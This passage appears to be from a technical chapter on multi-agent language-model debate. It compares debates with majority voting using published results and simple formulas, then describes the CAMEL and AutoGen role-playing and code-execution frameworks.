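In Du and colleagues' design, agents disagree only by chance. If all three copies make the same intuitive mistake, each one reads two confirmations of it. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, instead assign agents to disagree. They wanted to correct a related failure in single agents, which they named *degeneration of thought*, in which a model that is confident in an answer produces no new ideas when asked to reflect, even if the answer is wrong.

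An affirmative agent speaks first, and a negative agent, prompted to disagree, replies with its own reasons and answer. Both can read everything said so far. After each round, a judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution and, if so, ends it. If the judge hasn't found a correct solution after three rounds, it extracts the best answer from the whole transcript. The design works at temperature zero because the role prompts differ.

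In one example, Alice walks up a hill at 1 m/s and down again at 3 m/s, and the agents have to find her average speed. The affirmative agent averaged the two numbers and answered 2 m/s. The negative agent fairly objected that the problem didn't give the distance, but did not yet solve the problem. In the next round, it called the distance $d$ each way, which gives a total time of $d + d/3 = 4d/3$ and an average speed of $2d / (4d/3) = 1.5$ m/s, and the judge accepted this answer.

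Liang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on 200 arithmetic questions chosen to have a tempting wrong answer. It scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. Human raters scored its translations of Chinese sentences with ambiguous words 3.14 out of 5 without debate and 3.78 with it, compared with 3.41 for GPT-4 alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work as a case of a weaker model overtaking a stronger one. GPT-3.5-Turbo with debate did beat GPT-4 alone on the translations, but not on the arithmetic questions, where GPT-4 alone scored 51.0%.

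Liang and colleagues also report that debate produced much more varied translations than self-reflection (49.7 against 19.3 on their scale). This is weak evidence of fresh thinking, since the score compares the two sides and one of them was told to disagree. Agents told to dispute every point did worse than those told only that they need not fully agree.

A judge may favor debaters that use the same model as it does. When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, it preferred the GPT-4 side by 136 to 52 when that side was negative and by 120 to 77 when it was affirmative. Liang and colleagues interpret this as favoritism, but GPT-4 was also the stronger debater and may have given better answers. Results from a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report any for these pairings.

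Adding debaters lowered translation quality, from 3.69 with two to 3.49 with four, whereas arithmetic scores rose with more agents in Du and colleagues' experiments. Liang and colleagues found that debaters lost track of one another's views as the transcript grew. Models with longer contexts may cope better, so larger groups are still worth testing.

An older proposal has almost the same layout but a different purpose. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI on tasks too complicated for them to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lies are easier to refute than the truth. In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten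 digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it. Here the judge is weaker or less informed than the debaters, and the debate succeeds if the judge reaches the truth. Results from one kind of debate therefore don't necessarily apply to the other. Even if three equal agents gain little from talking to each other, a poorly informed judge may gain a lot from hearing two well-informed ones. The evidence on supervision is also mixed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that debates of one or two turns had not significantly helped judges answer questions about a story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a later experiment in which debate did help, with longer exchanges and judges who could question the debaters but could not read the story.

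### The choices in order

Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, classified 151 debate designs from 141 studies collected up to July 2025. Their counts show what developers usually choose, not what works best. They conclude that most of the common choices became standard by convention, without systematic comparison.

A developer first has to decide whether the agents run on the same model. The agents share a model in 81.5% of the designs and use different models in 27.8% (some studies try both). Copies of one model are easier to set up, and any gain is easier to attribute to the debate. Different models may make different mistakes, though a mixed team can also do well just because one member is strong. Du and colleagues tried ChatGPT with Bard on 20 school mathematics problems, which are too few to be conclusive. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved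 14, and the pair solved 17.

The next step is to choose personas, which can specify a background, a personality or a side to defend. About half of the designs give the agents different personas. Assigning sides is the most dependable way to produce disagreement, but the agents then disagree even when the first answer is right. The evidence for professional backgrounds is weaker. Du and colleagues' MMLU score rose from 71.1% to 74.2% when they cast the agents as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, but that difference is within the margin of error for 100 questions.

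An agent's description also affects how much weight other agents give its messages. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, all three models were more likely to adopt a peer's answer when the peer was described as having a strong track record rather than a poor one, with odds 1.8 to 6.7 times as high. Calling the peer a professor instead of a member of the public mattered much less, and had hardly any effect in two of the models. A developer who shows agents one another's descriptions should therefore leave out unsupported claims of reliability.

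The third choice is which agents read each other's responses. In 72.2% of the designs, every agent reads every other agent's response. With six agents, that means 30 responses to read per round, compared with 12 if each agent reads only two neighbors. Motger and colleagues cite experiments in which sparse connections maintained or improved accuracy with less computation, but a correct answer may then take several rounds to reach every agent. Having every agent report to a central one keeps the other agents' prompts short, but the central agent may misread a result, as an orchestrator can.

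A debate can also show agents all or only part of each other's responses. Batra and colleagues found that showing Qwen3.5-9B a peer's reasoning without its answer multiplied the odds of the model adopting that answer by 3.7, while showing the answer without the reasoning multiplied them by 1.8. Sending only answers saves tokens but leaves agents no reasoning to check.

Agents take turns simultaneously in 47.0% of designs and sequentially in 42.4%, and a few designs alternate. With simultaneous turns, all agents see the same material and the program can call them in parallel. With sequential turns, each agent can answer the latest objection, but the first speaker may influence everyone who follows. Randomizing the speaking order for each question prevents one agent from always having that advantage. ChatEval, a 2023 system in which agents debate the quality of a text, has versions of both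 kinds. In one, three agents speak in a fixed order. In another, they write at the same time and the program then shares all the responses. A third version adds an agent that summarizes each round.

Agents may also give confidence scores for their answers. The program can hide these scores, show them to the other agents or use them to weight the final vote. Du and colleagues found that agents reported high confidence in all their answers, so the scores need checking against actual accuracy before they influence the debate or the vote.

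Finally, the program has to pick an answer. Among the 97 designs in the survey with a defined method, 46.4% use a majority vote and 20.6% continue until the agents agree. In 13.4%, a judge evaluates the arguments, and the rest mostly use scores, weighted votes or averages. A judge can handle answers that a program can't count, such as translations, but it has its own biases.

### How many designs that makes

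Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *MALLM*, built an open-source framework in which a configuration file sets each of these parts separately. Its public demonstration offers the following options:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Persona | none; task expert; personality profile |
| Response style | simple; critical; reasoning steps without a solution |
| Discussion | everyone sees everything; each agent sees only the previous message; agents report to a central one; pairs argue before a central agent |
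| Decision | majority agreement; unanimity; one vote each; approval of any number of answers |

That gives $3 \times 3 \times 4 \times 4 = 144$ designs, not counting the choice of model or number of agents. Three possible models and three team sizes would raise the total to 1,296. Becker and colleagues ran 100 debates for each of the 144 designs, using Llama 3.3 70B and three agents, which took just over eight days on eight data-center GPUs.

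The smaller comparisons suggest that some parts of the setup matter more than others. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps, the four discussion formats scored between 60.8% and 62.9% with Llama 3 70B, which is within the variation between runs. A single chain of reasoning scored 56.9% with far fewer calls. Response style had a larger effect on the smaller Llama 3 8B. Agents scored 61.4% with the critical style, 58.6% with the simple one, and 52.2% with the style that made them share reasoning but withhold solutions.

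The best way for agents to decide on an answer depended on the test. With the 8B model, voting scored 54.8% on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, while debating until the agents agreed scored 28.4%. On three knowledge tests, agreement scored 1 to 5 points higher than voting. Becker and colleagues conclude that voting suits reasoning and agreement suits knowledge. But the two methods were level on StrategyQA, which is also a reasoning test, so this rule is only a reasonable first guess.

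It is safer to start with three agents and one exchange, change one part at a time, and test the chosen design on new questions than to try every combination and keep the best. With 100 questions, a measured accuracy of 60% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the best of 144 scores may be highest by luck. Each run's record should include the exact prompts, because descriptions can be wrong. For example, the MALLM paper describes a voting method in which agents distribute up to 25 points among the answers, but the printed prompt gives them 10.

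## Testing a debate against a simple vote

In a debate between equal agents, every agent first answers alone. A program can take a majority vote on those first answers before any agent reads another's, without any more model calls. If the rest of the debate doesn't produce better answers than that vote, the developer could have stopped after the first round and saved most of the tokens.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares debate with a simple vote, using five agents on seven benchmarks. The benchmarks cover arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), medicine and formal logic (both from MMLU), common sense (two tests), and judging which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The debates follow the procedure of Du and colleagues, with some variants. Rounds are counted excluding the initial answers, so each agent answers three times in a two-round debate. That debate takes 15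 model calls, and the vote takes five.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.05% | 62.03% |
| Debate, all read all, two exchanges | 73.77% | 69.29% |
| Debate, all read all, five exchanges | 70.50% | 67.61% |
| Debate, each reads some of the others, two exchanges | 73.30% | 69.90% |
| Debate through a central agent, two exchanges | 65.51% | 60.94% |
| Majority vote on the first answers | 76.91% | 72.42% |

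Voting scored highest for both models, and when all agents read one another, five exchanges did worse than two. But for Qwen, voting's entire lead over the two-exchange debate comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, the two methods are within 0.2 points of each other. For Llama, voting still leads by 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded. These results are stronger evidence that the exchanges didn't help than that they did harm.

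Results were similar with stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the debate 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, one exchange changed the result by a point or less on each of four benchmarks.

The 2023 experiments favored debate, and the code used to extract answers may have been part of the reason. When Choi and colleagues extracted Qwen's GSM8K answers with the older rules, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. The vote won by 94.0% to 88.7% when they told agents to end with the answer in a fixed format. The older rules had marked many correct responses wrong, which lowered the vote's score more than debate's.

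### Why counting answers changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simplified agent that treats each answer it reads as one more piece of evidence. The agent holds a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each possible answer $k$. These numbers are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. If option 1 is correct and the numbers add up to $A$, the agent gives the correct answer with probability

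$$p = \frac{\alpha_1}{A}$$

The agent then reads $n$ answers, including its own, and adds one to $\alpha_k$ for every answer $k$ it sees. If all agents hold the same belief, each answer is correct with probability $p$, so the agent expects to read $np$ correct ones. Its expected belief after the exchange is

$$E[p'] = \frac{\alpha_1 + np}{A + n} = \frac{pA + np}{A + n} = p$$

A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is a *martingale*. Suppose there are two possible answers, the agents hold beliefs $(3, 2)$, and each reads five answers. The starting belief in the correct answer is $3/5 = 0.6$. On average three of the five answers are correct, so the expected next belief is also $(3+3)/(5+5) = 0.6$. The belief can still change in a particular debate, since five correct answers raise it to 0.8 and five wrong ones lower it to 0.3.

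The theorem covers the accuracy of the average agent, but the accuracy of the vote can still fall. Before the exchange, five independent agents with these beliefs produce a correct majority with probability 0.683. Afterwards, all five beliefs depend on the same five answers, which makes the agents' mistakes more alike. Voting works because agents make different mistakes, so the probability of a correct majority falls to 0.667, averaged over every possible count of correct answers among those five.

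The proof depends mainly on the assumption that agents count their peers' answers without judging the arguments. In the concert example, agent B switched to 40 because it had checked A's equation. In the proof's model, A's answer would count as one vote for 40 against two for 38.4, however good the equation is. The proof also requires that each answer carries the same weight, and that the answers an agent reads are correct as often, on average, as its own. This second condition holds for identical agents that all read one another, but may not hold for agents in a ring, which read only their neighbors. For a mix of language models, Choi and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the group's average belief stays constant if all agents read one another and hold their beliefs equally firmly. The proof's model does not cover tools that return new facts during the debate.

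Real agents behave like these counters on some tasks. From round one to round five, the average accuracy of Qwen's agents stayed at 80.2% on medicine and rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on a common-sense test, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The published figures start after the first exchange, so they omit the agents' independent answers. On arithmetic, the first figure is 54.0%, although single runs of the same model averaged 81.4%. If the first exchange caused that drop, the agents did much worse than a martingale, whose expected value stays constant. Answers that the program couldn't extract may explain part of the gap.

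### A vote with the same tokens

A debate that beats the first-round vote might still do no better than a vote given the debate's full token budget, so researchers need to test it against that vote too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also requires researchers to choose which resource to match between the debate and the vote before they see any results.

Take three agents and two rounds, counting the independent answers as round one. The question takes 200 tokens and an answer 800, so the answer's share of a sample is $r = 0.8$. The first round costs $3 \times 1{,}000 = 3{,}000$ tokens. In the second, each agent rereads the question, reads two answers and writes a new one, which comes to 2,600 tokens per agent and 7,800 in all. The debate costs 10,800 tokens, or 10.8 samples, as the token formula also gives:

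$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r = 6 + 6 \times 0.8 = 10.8$$

The fair opponent for this debate is a vote over 11 samples, almost four times as many as the first round contains.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with a simple vote, using Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7%. A vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points against the debate to 3.5 points in its favor, so a small benefit from debate is still possible. A *mixture of agents*, in which a further model call combines the agents' answers, scored clearly lower than the vote, by 7.2 points.

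The debate also made the agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer. All five gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore trust many more wrong answers after a debate than before it.

The experiment included a *placebo* debate, a control that deserves wider use. The program replaced each peer's message with one about a different question, cut or repeated to the same length. Agents that read these messages scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points below the real debate, so most of the debate's accuracy evidently didn't depend on what the other agents wrote.

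### How general the result is

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reexamined the tables of nine published studies, which contain 516 multi-agent configurations. For 318 comparisons, the tables include both a single-answer baseline and one that combines several samples. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 of them, but lost its lead in 53 of those when the baseline combined several samples. Most of those 53 leads had been small enough to be noise. The multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines with repeated samples or a matched budget.

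Only two of the nine studies behind that average matched a budget, and in those the deficit was just 1.2 points. Six of the nine set out to audit multi-agent claims, so they aren't a fair sample of the literature. The nine also include the studies by Choi and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Tran and Kiela, so the audit compares their results rather than independently confirming them. One study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations.

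*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Each method could make about six model calls. The baseline was a single call that told the model to think step by step.

No method clearly won in more than 14% of the 36 pairings of model and benchmark. Du and colleagues' procedure won 13.9%, tied 44.4% and lost 41.7%. Liang and colleagues' debate with two sides and a judge won none. Adding agents or rounds rarely helped. The debate with a judge corrected many wrong answers but also made many right ones wrong, while Du and colleagues' procedure did both less often.

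Prompting explains part of this gap. The agents in Du and colleagues' debate procedure were not told to think step by step, and adding that instruction improved their scores. The self-consistency prompts already included it, and with GPT-4o-mini self-consistency beat the debate procedure on six of the seven benchmarks where both were run. A fair test would give both methods the same instruction.

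Tools can instead make a comparison favor the multi-agent method. With GPT-4o-mini, a method called AgentVerse scored about 85.5% on the programming test HumanEval, while a single call to the model scored 78.1%. But AgentVerse also ran the programs and showed the agents the results. The comparison shows that running code is useful, but a single agent can run code too.

### When agents hold different evidence

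All these tests gave every agent the same question and the same facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that in this case the messages add no information about the answer. Let $X$ be the shared evidence, $Y$ the correct answer and $H$ the complete transcript of the debate. The agents produce $H$ from $X$ and from random choices that have nothing to do with $Y$. It follows that

$$I(Y; H \mid X) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(Y \mid X, H) = P(Y \mid X)$$

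where $I(Y; H \mid X)$ is the amount that $H$ reveals about $Y$ to a reader who already has $X$. A perfect reader of the evidence would learn nothing from the transcript.

Like Tran and Kiela's inequality, this proof holds only for perfect readers. In practice, A's equation can help B even though it contains no new facts about the concert. The proof does show that when the evidence is shared, an exchange can help only by applying more computation to it. Repeated sampling also does this, and only an experiment, not the proof, can show whether debate or voting works better.

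When agents hold different evidence, messages can give them information they lack. Some questions can't be answered without every agent's evidence. Suppose three agents each see a different fair coin flip and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. An agent needs all three results to know, because two results still leave a 50% chance of either answer. A vote among agents who each see one flip is therefore no better than chance, however many samples it includes.

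Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested whether agents achieve this possible gain, using 200 artificial problems in which five Llama 3.1 8B agents had to choose among four candidates. Each agent saw four shared criteria that favored the wrong candidate, plus two of the six remaining criteria, which favored the right one. The agents had to pool these six to see that the shared criteria were misleading.

| Method | Correct |
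|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Debate among agents with partial evidence | 18.2% |
| Vote over 30 answers based on partial evidence | 1.0% |
| Debate with messages from other problems | 24.8% |
| Random choice | 25.0% |

The debate beat a vote that used about as many tokens by 17 points but still did worse than guessing. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of the problems, and in one set of first answers, 79% named the wrong candidate. Agents did better with irrelevant messages than with real ones, though that version used 48% more tokens. The debate may therefore have beaten the vote mostly because it made agents doubt their first answers, not because they shared facts. The fix that used the fewest tokens was to put all the evidence in one prompt, which took 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate. A debate makes sense here only when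 the evidence can't be put in one prompt, for example because of permissions or length. In that case, the debate prompt should require agents to list all the relevant information they hold.

### When another round does harm

A round can correct some answers and corrupt others. Suppose that an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability 0.3 (the correction rate), and that an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability 0.1 (the corruption rate). If a share $p$ of agents is right, the expected change in one round is

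$$0.3(1-p) - 0.1p = 0.3 - 0.4p$$

This is zero at $p = 0.75$. In general, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{\text{correction rate}}{\text{correction rate} + \text{corruption rate}}$$

Agents that start at 60% accuracy rise to 66% after one round and 69.6% after two, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84% after one. Each wrong agent is three times as likely to switch as each right one, but at 90% accuracy there are nine times as many right agents, so more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Debate should therefore help most on questions that the model often gets wrong. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* reports that pattern across 62 datasets, with larger gains where the model's accuracy was lower.

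The threshold describes the average agent, so the result of a vote may not follow it. Debate also doesn't cause every switch, because an agent that answers again without reading any messages will sometimes change its answer by chance. If it has a 70% chance of being right each time, its correction rate is 0.7 and its corruption rate is 0.3, so the threshold is 0.7 and the expected change in accuracy is zero.

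The formula treats both rates as constant, but agents are more likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shares it. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found this in groups of three agents made up of various combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two exchanges, using 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and repeating each test five times.

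Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, a common-sense test, in seven on MMLU, and in four on GSM8K. It lowered the accuracy of a group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent from 58.2% to 50.2% on CommonsenseQA, from 51.8% to 43.6% on MMLU, and from 82.6% to 75.8% on GSM8K, even though Llama, the stronger model, was in the majority. But a group with one agent of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on GSM8K, so mixing models of different ability doesn't always lower accuracy.

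Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize their total payoff. The instruction gave agents no better way to tell which answers were correct. It didn't reduce the number of correct answers they abandoned, and in many cases the number rose.

Sometimes agents change their answers without any new argument. In a case from Zhang and colleagues, three agents had to name the feeling of someone having fun. Two answered "pleasure" and one "laughter". After reading one another's answers, all three switched, so the majority answer changed from "pleasure" to "laughter". Each agent's explanation was essentially that the other view also had merit.

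Adding agents to a debate doesn't correct a false belief they share. In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu assume that each agent infers an underlying idea from the question and its peers' responses, then answers from that idea alone. Under this assumption, they prove that the chance of a round changing the leading idea approaches zero as the number of identical agents grows. They also prove that average accuracy falls as more agents share the same misconception. Different models may well share a misconception, because much of their training data is the same.

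### Ways to make the exchange worth more

These results have prompted several proposals for better debates. Each changes something that the simple model of counting agents leaves out, and needs to be tested against a stronger baseline than a vote over one model's first answers.

#### Mixed models

Zhang and colleagues suggest using models with different strengths. Their Heter-MAD randomly sends each call in a debate to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. With Du and colleagues' debate procedure, this mix averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks, higher than the same debate with only GPT-4o-mini (74.3%) or only Llama (69.9%).

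The mixed debate didn't necessarily improve on having no debate. Zhang and colleagues compare it with the average of the two models, which the weaker one lowers. In their results, GPT-4o-mini averages 77.0% over the same benchmarks in a single call with step-by-step instructions. Self-consistency with that model beat the mixed debate on five of the seven benchmarks. A team that has two models should also test a vote over independent answers from both, since that benefits from their different mistakes without the models exchanging answers.

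#### Diverse starting answers

A debate can more easily reach the right answer if an agent proposes it at the start. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* samples ten answers and starts the debate with five that include as many different ones as possible. This method needs no training, and with Qwen2.5-7B it raised the share of debates with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%.

The debates then beat a five-answer vote on most of the benchmarks, but on the full MMLU they did worse, by 2.1 points with Qwen and 2.4 with Llama 3.1 8B. Selecting for variety discards information about how often each answer came up. If seven of ten samples give the answer 40, that is a reason to believe it, but a selection of five might include it only once or twice. A vote over all ten samples would be the natural comparison.

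Estornell and Liu apply a similar idea between rounds by passing on only the responses that differ most from one another. They prove that this makes agents less likely to settle on a misconception that at least half of them hold. The rule also weakens the majority's influence when the majority is right, and a developer can't tell in advance whether it is. Estornell and Liu also propose keeping the responses most relevant to the question and asking models to find and refute misconceptions in the responses. They report that all three changes improved debates on four benchmarks.

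#### Calibrated confidence

Agents could also give more weight to answers that are more likely to be right. Return to the agents with beliefs $(3, 2)$, and suppose that they read three right answers and two wrong ones. If the right answers count for 0.8 each and the wrong ones for 0.4, the belief rises from 0.6 to

$$\frac{3 + 3 \times 0.8}{5 + 3 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.4} = \frac{5.4}{8.2} \approx 0.66$$

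If the weights are reversed, so that agents are more confident in the wrong answers, it falls to 0.54. If agents are equally confident in every answer, as Du and colleagues found, it stays at 0.6. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* contains a proof that expected belief rises when agents are more confident in correct answers. The result depends largely on that assumption, so the researchers trained agents to give accurate confidence scores from 0 to 10 and to use other agents' scores.

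Combined with diverse starting answers, this beat a five-answer vote by about 2.5 points, averaged over eight test scores for each of two models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that the training didn't include, Qwen rose from 33.5% to 36.1% and Llama from 29.0% to 35.2%. But a version trained to pick the best answer without confidence scores reached 35.3% and 35.0%, so most of the GPQA gain came from something other than confidence. The comparison also seems to be between trained debaters and a vote by the untrained model. Testing a vote among the trained agents, weighted by their confidence scores, would show whether debate still improves the results after training.

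#### Protecting correct answers

Choi and colleagues measured how much a debate could gain if agents never abandoned a right answer. They locked each agent's answer as soon as it was right, which raised Qwen's average to 82.9% after five exchanges. This requires the answer key, so no real system can do it. Two practical versions use the majority answer instead. In one, agents keep any answer that matches the previous round's majority. In the other, each agent adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30%. Both averaged about 76.3% after two exchanges, better than the ordinary debate but below the vote's 76.9%.

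An outside check, such as a test suite for a program, offers more protection when the task has one. Suppose that in the earlier example a checker accepts every change to a right answer but only one in ten changes to a wrong answer. The corruption rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the threshold rises from 0.75 to $0.3/0.31 \approx 0.97$. For a fair comparison, the vote must then have the checker too, because the checker could discard samples that fail.

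### A test that a team can run

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters or small commercial models from 2024, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that results from Llama 3.1 8B need not hold for frontier models. A stronger model may be better at judging arguments, which would raise its correction rate. It also starts with more right answers to lose. The balance could differ for each model and task, so a team should measure it on its own:

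1. Choose the questions, the measure of success and the resource to match before running anything. Total tokens are usually the best choice. Tune the prompts and number of rounds on separate questions. In a simulation of 20 designs with no real advantage, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that ignoring the cost of the search led to a false claim of a gain 24.6% of the time.
2. Require the final answer in a fixed format, and read by hand any response from which the program can't extract one.
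3. Run the debate. Save every agent's answer in every round, and count the input and output tokens of every call.
4. Take a vote on the saved first-round answers. If the debate isn't ahead, use the vote.
5. If it is ahead, divide the debate's average token count by that of one sample and round up. Vote over that many independent samples, with the same instructions, tools and mix of models. For written reports, let one further call merge the samples, and include its tokens.
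6. Run two controls. In one, agents revise their answers without reading anyone else's. In the other, they read messages about different questions. If either does as well as the debate, the gain didn't come from the arguments.
7. Calculate the correction and corruption rates for each round, and compare them with those of the agents that revised alone. Drop any round that lowers the final vote on the tuning questions.
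8. Compare the methods question by question, and report the uncertainty along with the difference.

For the last step, let $b$ be the number of questions that only the debate got right, $c$ the number that only the vote got right, and $n$ the total. The debate leads by $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

Suppose $b = 30$, $c = 22$ and $n = 400$. The debate is 2 points ahead with a standard error of 1.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from −1.5 to +5.5 points and the team can't yet claim a gain. With the same proportions over 1,600 questions, the interval would run from +0.2 to +3.8 points. The team could then claim that its debate beats a vote that uses the same amount of compute, though the gain might be only a fraction of a point.

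## Setting up role-playing pairs and group chats

In a debate, every agent works on the same question. Agents can also have different jobs, such as planning the work, writing code or checking it. They take turns in a conversation, so the developer has to keep each agent to its job and decide who speaks next.

### One agent instructs, the other executes

The simplest such conversation has two agents. Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *CAMEL*, designed one that starts from a rough idea and two roles. The idea might be a trading bot for the stock market, with a stock trader giving instructions and a Python programmer following them. The conversation then runs as follows:

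1. A separate model call, the *task specifier*, turns the idea into a concrete task. The trading bot became a program that monitors opinions about a stock on social media and trades on them.
2. The program gives each agent a role prompt with the task, both roles and the rules of the conversation.
3. The instructing agent sends one instruction, along with any input it requires.
4. The executing agent replies with a specific solution and asks for the next instruction.
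5. The agents repeat steps 3 and 4 until the instructing agent judges that the task is complete and sends a fixed marker that ends the conversation.

Both agents read the whole conversation. Let $M_t$ be the conversation after exchange $t$, $U$ the instructing agent and $A$ the executing agent. The next instruction $I$ and solution $S$ are

$$I_{t+1} = U(M_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1}), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(I_{t+1}, S_{t+1})\}$$

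The task specifier helps people who don't know enough about a field to describe the task themselves. But its prompt also includes an instruction to be creative, and the specifier added the social media monitoring itself. A developer can catch unwanted additions by showing the user the specified task before the agents start.

Li and colleagues generated 25,000 of these conversations with gpt-3.5-turbo and identified four main breakdowns. Some agents swapped roles, so that the programmer gave instructions and the trader followed them. Some agents meant to carry out instructions only repeated them, and others promised to act but never did. Some pairs thanked each other or said goodbye endlessly, sometimes while recognizing that they were stuck.

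The role prompts include rules against most of these failures. They forbid swapping roles and require a specific solution instead of a promise, and the end marker gives the pair a way to stop. The failures happened anyway, so the program also cuts off a conversation if the executing agent gives an instruction or the total reaches 40 messages.

Li and colleagues compared CAMEL's solutions with single gpt-3.5-turbo answers on 100 general tasks and 100 coding tasks. On the general tasks, people preferred CAMEL's solution in 76.3% of 453 responses and the single answer in 10.4%, and called the rest a draw. GPT-4, used as a judge, picked CAMEL's solution on 73% of the general tasks and 76% of the coding tasks.

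These figures probably overstate what the conversation contributed. GPT-4 summarized each conversation into a final solution, while the single answers came straight from the weaker gpt-3.5-turbo, so judges may have preferred GPT-4's writing. CAMEL also used many more model calls. A fairer baseline would have had GPT-4 summarize several independent gpt-3.5-turbo answers into one.

### Messages, code and people in AutoGen

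Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report in *AutoGen* that CAMEL failed on most of the problems they gave it, mainly because its agents couldn't run code or use other tools. Their own framework makes code and human input part of the conversation.

AutoGen's basic unit is the *conversable agent*, a software object that sends and receives messages and keeps a history of both. It can produce a reply with a language model, a tool or a person, so an AutoGen agent doesn't have to contain a model at all. When a message arrives, the agent does the following:

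1. It adds the message to its history.
2. If the message meets a termination condition, such as containing an agreed word, it stops.
3. Otherwise, it calls its reply function. This may query a model, run code, ask a person or hold a side conversation with another agent.
4. It sends the reply back to the sender, which goes through the same steps.

Two agents can therefore keep a conversation going without a central controller. The usual pair is an *assistant*, which uses a language model, and a *user proxy*, which runs code and can ask a person for input. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the pair has to simplify

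$$\frac{\sqrt{160}}{\sqrt{252}} \times \frac{\sqrt{245}}{\sqrt{108}}$$

The assistant replies with a short Python program. The user proxy runs it and sends back the output, $5\sqrt{42}/27$, with a status code indicating success. The assistant then ends the conversation. If the program had crashed, the proxy would have returned the error message, and the assistant would have had to fix the code and try again, under the instructions in its role prompt.

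A setting determines when the user proxy asks a person to respond. When asked, the person can answer, give a hint or skip the turn. If they skip it, the proxy runs the code as usual. Wu and colleagues recommend asking a person on every turn at first, to find problems with the prompts, and turning this off once the system works on a small scale. The proxy then runs whatever code the model writes, so the code should run in a container where it can't damage anything else.

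### Three AutoGen experiments

AutoGen's assistant and user proxy, using GPT-4, solved 69.48% of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, while GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%. GPT-4 alone couldn't run code, so Python may account for the whole gain. ChatGPT with its Code Interpreter, which lets a single model run code, is a closer comparison. Wu and colleagues gave both systems three attempts at each of two hard problems. AutoGen succeeded in five of its six attempts and Code Interpreter in two. AutoGen also did better on a set of 120 hard problems, but the two systems have different prompts, which could explain the difference just as well as the second agent could.

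ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. An assistant chose actions and a second agent carried them out. On 134 tasks, this pair averaged 54%, the same as ReAct, a single-agent method that alternates reasoning with actions. With a third agent, the average rose to 69%. The third agent gave reminders, such as that the assistant must pick up an object before examining it. It gave them at the start and whenever the assistant proposed the same action three times in a row. The researchers chose the reminders by studying failed attempts. A few lines of ordinary code could add them to a single agent's prompt, so the result is stronger evidence for well-timed hints than for a third agent.

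The experiment with OptiGuide, which writes code to answer questions about supply chains, tests the division of work more directly. One agent writes the code and another, the *safeguard*, decides whether it is safe to run. Wu and colleagues compared this with a single agent that did both jobs, on 100 tasks, half of them unsafe. They measured the F1 score for identifying unsafe code, which falls if the checker misses unsafe code or rejects safe code. Separating the jobs raised it by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo. The experiment didn't control for the compute used by the safeguard's extra model calls, but the result fits the idea that a checker works better when it isn't also the author. The smaller gain with GPT-4 suggests that stronger models may benefit less from the separation.

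### Choosing the next speaker

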